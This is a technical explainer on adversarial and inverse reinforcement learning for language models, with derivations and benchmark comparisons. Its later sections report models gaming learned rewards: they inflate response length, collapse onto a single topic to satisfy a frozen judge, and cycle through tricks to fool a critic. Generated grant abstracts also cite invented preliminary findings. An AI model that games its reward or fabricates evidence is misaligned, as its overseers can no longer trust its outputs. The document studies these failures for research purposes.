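Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition appends the token to the text, so it is deterministic and known. The language model is the policy, and an episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. This specifies every part of the decision process except the reward.

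The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning maximises this sum over the example responses, so it is behaviour cloning. The expert is the source of the examples, often a stronger model. Fine-tuning has the same weakness as behaviour cloning in general, because the model trains on the expert's text but must later continue its own.

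Practice may help less with text than with robots, because a model cannot delete a token it has written. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy corridor in which the agent's moves go wrong 10% of the time. Practice raised the agent's success rate by over 11% when it could return from a wrong turn, but made no difference beyond the margin of error when it could not.

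A discriminator trained on the model's own samples can still add something that fine-tuning lacks, especially when the examples contain answers without the reasoning behind them. As Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain, the likelihood of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is then a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z\pi(z,a\mid q).$$

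A language model can produce far too many chains of reasoning to sum over, but a discriminator that takes only answers as input avoids the sum. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer, the discriminator scores the answer, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to high-scoring answers more likely.

### Scoring tokens or whole responses

Matching state-action pairs is a weaker goal than matching whole trajectories for a robot, but the two goals coincide for text, because each state contains its whole history. For example, the two-state machine governed by a coin toss had the same occupancy measure as a machine that slips 34% of the time. If we write out their actions as text, a discriminator that reads the text so far can soon tell the two machines apart.

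Token-level and response-level discriminators still give the model different rewards. The best token-level discriminator compares how likely the expert and the model are to produce the text so far, so its log-odds after token $t$ are

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k\le t}\log\frac{\pi_E(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})}{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})}.$$

Each token's score includes the evidence from all earlier tokens. Suppose the expert slips 10% of the time, the model slips 20% of the time, and the model writes "continue, slip, return, continue". The scores after each token are 0.12, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.46. A response-level discriminator gives only the last score. The token scores add up to −1.49, but they would add up to −0.56 if the slip came one step later, although the two sequences are equally probable. Adding up token scores therefore penalises early mistakes more than late ones, and correct tokens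 after a mistake also score badly.

Adding up per-token scores also brings back GAIL's bias towards long episodes. With an uninformative discriminator, a 50-token answer gets a total reward of 35 and a 500-token answer gets 347. Giving one reward for the whole response, or averaging over its tokens, avoids this bias.

### Why AIRL's recovery theorem does not carry over

AIRL learns $f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, and under the conditions given earlier, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. One condition is a connected successor graph, which joins two states if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Text breaks this condition because each prefix has only one predecessor. For example, only "The sky" leads to "The sky is", so the graph joins "The sky is" only to its siblings, such as "The sky was" and "The sky looks". The successors of one prefix are therefore never connected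 to the successors of another.

The effect on the proof is severe. Let $\Delta=h-V$ be the error in the potential, as before. At the saddle point,

$$\gamma\Delta(s')=\Delta(s)-\big(g(s)-r(s)\big)$$

for every successor $s'$ of $s$. On a connected graph, these equations force $\Delta$ to be constant. On a tree we can choose any function $g$ of the text so far, start with any $\Delta$ for the prompt, and work outwards. Each equation sets $\Delta$ for one group of siblings, and no other prefix leads to that group, so the equations never conflict. Every state-only reward therefore fits the expert equally well, including a reward of zero everywhere.

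Suppose a language model writes the machine's log. On the two-state machine, $g$ had to be 2.336 higher in Working than in Stopped. When the state is the whole log, $g$ can instead be zero. If $h$ is zero for an empty log, it is $-0.105/0.9=-0.117$ after "continue" and $-2.303/0.9=-2.558$ after "slip". Values for longer logs follow in the same way. The discriminator still outputs $1/2$ on every token, but $h$ contains all the information about the expert. A new model trained on $g$ to write a long log would slip about 39% of the time, the same rate as with no reward.

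In practice a neural network gives similar values to similar texts, which favours some rewards over others. This bias comes from the network, not the demonstrations. If both $g$ and $h$ depended only on whether the machine was running, the problem would have two states again and the gap of 2.336 would return. But restricting them this way requires knowing in advance which parts of the text matter.

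Treating all finished texts as one end state would reconnect the graph, since a text can usually stop at any point. But a state-only reward could not then score finished answers, because every answer would share the same end state, and the last unfinished prefix would get the same reward whether or not the model stopped there.

### Where adversarial training improves the answers

Wulfmeier and colleagues' main results favour a method without a discriminator. They fine-tuned models on summarisation, school mathematics and translation, and compared likelihood training with GAIL and with a version of IQ-Learn, which learns a $Q$ function in place of a reward. Their version adds one term to the fine-tuning loss:

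$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

The squared quantity is the reward that the policy and its values imply, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. With $\lambda$ chosen on separate data, the method raised the BLEU score on English-to-German translation from 32.3 to 34.6. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Models from the T5 family improved modestly on mathematics and summaries, and their outputs were more varied. GAIL worked on T5 only if it started from a model already trained by maximum likelihood, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, the family used for translation.

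Later methods get better results from a discriminator, mostly on reasoning tasks. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces R-AIRL, which trains a critic to score the tokens of a chain of reasoning. R-AIRL uses AIRL's reward formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, but with an ordinary classifier that isn't split into $g$ and $h$. The critic's positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any model reasoning that reaches the expert's answer. Its negative examples are the model's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted.

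In RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, a critic compares the expert's answer with the model's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic, which reasons before deciding. The model gets a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller one for a tie. The tie option matters because a critic that must judge single answers can only guess once the model matches the expert, which makes the reward noisy.

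*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces the simplest of these designs, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). A separate judge model reads the question and one answer, but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability $D$ that the answer is a reference answer. The model being trained receives $D$ as its reward, or zero if its output has the wrong format.

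The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Countdown-Code puts the same kind of puzzle inside a Python file. In the chemistry task, the model must give a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Task | Adversarial method | Fine-tuning | Adversarial | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
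| GSM8K (school mathematics) | R-AIRL | 70.1 | 85.8 | not shown |
| Countdown | RARO | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath (harder mathematics) | RARO | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication | RAL | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code | RAL | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | RAL | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

Much of the adversarial methods' lead over fine-tuning in the RARO and RAL rows probably comes from reasoning. The fine-tuned models learned to give the answer directly, which almost never works for multiplying four-digit numbers. On molecular formulas, where a model can learn to answer directly, fine-tuning beats the adversarial method by 13 points.

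The GSM8K result is different because people had written out the reasoning, so models could learn from it through fine-tuning too. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning on GSM8K with all three models tested. On two other benchmarks, covering medicine and general science, its gains were at most 2.5 points, about the size of the margins of error, and one of the three models did worse with R-AIRL than with fine-tuning.

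These tasks also suit adversarial training because most have one right answer, so matching the expert's answer means being correct. R-AIRL sorts the model's reasoning by whether it reaches the expert's answer, and RARO's critic receives the expert's answer alongside the model's. In both cases the demonstrations can serve as an answer key, which makes the lack of a verifier less restrictive. RAL is a harder test of training without a verifier because its judge scores answers without an answer key.

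RAL's success depended on a capable judge and long training. On Countdown-Code, the model reached 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the verifier baselines. RAL's leads over the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margins of error, but its lead on molecular formulas is clear. Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL leads on molecular formulas because the judge can give partial credit. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when a verifier marks them all wrong, but a judge can still score the closest answer highest.

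These methods are intended for open-ended writing, which is harder to evaluate. With GPT-5 as the judge, RARO's poems beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning. Bou and colleagues used RAL to train a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles alone. Evaluators who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate tried to identify the generated abstract in pairs of one real and one generated. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21–37% for three leading commercial models. Five AI judges were more accurate, choosing wrongly 35% of the time for RAL and at most 4% for every other model.

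The margin of error for the human evaluators was about 9 points, so the improvement over the untrained model is uncertain. The commercial models also could not learn from the reference abstracts. The generated abstracts cited preliminary findings that the model had invented, so an abstract could be convincing without being sound.

### A discriminator over eight named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that limits the discriminator's input to eight numbers per response: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the response's length, and the shares of five topics. The discriminator is a logistic classifier that uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to separate the expert's responses from the model's, and the reward is $\log D$. People can read the classifier's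 weights, much as they could read the taxi drivers' preferences in maximum-entropy IRL.

GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B model, judging each pair in both orders. Pairs with conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the percentage of untied comparisons that the trained model won.

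| Training | From the original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9 | 82.0 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own responses, without a separate reward. Starting from the original model, PARED did no better than training on the plain ratings, so the discriminator added nothing measurable. After fine-tuning, training on the plain ratings made the model worse, while PARED improved it. This suggests that it helps to learn how the expert balances the features instead of maximising the ratings.

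The result did not hold in every experiment. With Gemma 3-4B, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, but using the plain ratings raised it to 75.9%. With Qwen2.5-3B on a different dataset, PARED won 71.7% of comparisons without fine-tuning and 66.6% with it. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that all the demonstrations came from AI models and that a single AI judge may favour certain styles.

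### Rewards that track length or style

Wiliński and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned Qwen model against a discriminator fitted once and then frozen. Average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532, and the win rate was only 58.1%. Responses grew because the discriminator rewarded length. In the discriminator for adult responses, the weight on length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, was 2.57, and the weight on its square was 2.75. Growing from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore multiplied the discriminator's estimated odds that a response came from the expert by about ten, before counting interactions with other features. By the end of training, the model's response outscored the expert's in about 92% of random pairs.

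A short calculation shows why a frozen discriminator encourages this kind of excess. Language-model training usually replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, of weight $\beta$, on the KL divergence from a reference model. Cai and colleagues give the policy that maximises a reward $r$ under this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose $r$ is the log-odds of a perfect discriminator between the expert and the reference model. The result is then

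$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ this is exactly the expert's distribution, but a smaller $\beta$ exaggerates every difference between the expert and the reference model. For example, if the reference model slips 20% of the time on a single choice on the machine and the expert slips 10% of the time, the trained model slips 10% of the time at $\beta=1$, 4.7% at $\beta=0.5$ and less than 0.01% at $\beta=0.1$. The exaggeration helps here because slips are mistakes, but it is harmful if the expert's answers are merely a little longer than the reference model's.

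Refitting the discriminator during training corrects the excess. Once the model writes long responses, length becomes evidence that a response came from the model, so the reward for length falls. With refitting, PARED's responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose from 58.1% to the 85.8% in the table. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen discriminator and 84.6% for a refitted one. Without the length feature, PARED also reached 84.6% when it skipped the initial fine-tuning. The 72.1% in the table therefore seems to be due more to the length feature than to the lack of fine-tuning.

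In Wulfmeier and colleagues' summarisation tests, GAIL's reward was positive for every token, so the model often wrote until it reached the length limit. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss to GAIL's objective kept the summaries to a sensible length.

A frozen judge can also reward a narrow style or subject. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge. They told the judge that real abstracts were biomedical and showed it a real one for comparison. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a judge trained alongside the model, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and their variety returned to about its starting level.

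A critic refitted only on the latest responses may also lose its ability to detect earlier tricks. Cai and colleagues saw their model cycle through a fixed set of ways to fool the critic, so they drew half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all past answers. On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this store lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, slightly below fine-tuning. Even with the store, the rewards still oscillated on poetry.

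A discriminator can also succeed by recognising who wrote a text instead of judging how good it is. R-AIRL addresses this by including the model's own writing among the positive examples and text in the expert's style among the negatives. Wiliński and colleagues describe an earlier method by Sun and van der Schaar that takes its positive examples from a fine-tuned model instead of the expert, so both classes come from closely related models.

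### Whether the reward is reusable

Better answers show that the reward was useful during training, but showing that it is reusable requires applying it to another task or to text it did not help produce. R-AIRL has the most evidence of reuse. In one test, its critics, which had trained alongside other models and often on other subjects, chose among 16 attempts at each question by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model. All 18 combinations of critic and task beat a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. With many attempts per question, however, a majority vote worked better than the reward alone, and a vote weighted by the reward worked best.

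R-AIRL's critics could also locate errors. The test changed one number or operator in a correct solution and used the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens to locate the change. This makes sense if the scores accumulate evidence as $\ell_t$ does, because a mistake then lowers every later score but causes only one sharp drop. The largest drop fell within one token of the error in 48–66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The critics had already trained on expert solutions with inserted errors, so the test may be easier than finding natural mistakes. Scoring every token made training less stable. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% with a reward for every token, compared with 85.8% when the critic scored only the last one.

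Cai and colleagues used RARO's critic to choose among 16 of the model's own answers in a knockout tournament, without an expert answer for comparison. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6%, so the critic had learned something about correctness beyond how to compare answers with a key. However, Cai and colleagues note that the critic may pick very different answers at different points in training, so it does not provide a fixed description of what the expert wanted.

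Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the reward implied by IQ-Learn, which uses no discriminator, also correlated with standard quality metrics for text the model had written. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same calculation gave correlations near zero.

PARED's reward was only modestly useful when Wiliński and colleagues used it to choose the best of 16 responses from another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen response beat a random one in 58.2% of untied comparisons. The discriminator could distinguish that model's responses from the expert's quite well, but this is a different task from ranking responses from the same model. The frozen discriminator without the length feature is better evidence for a lasting reward, because training with it raised the original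 model's win rate to 83.2% even though it stayed fixed throughout. But that was the same model it had been fitted against. None of the main language-model experiments trained a new policy on a finished reward, as Fu and colleagues and Ni and colleagues did with robots.
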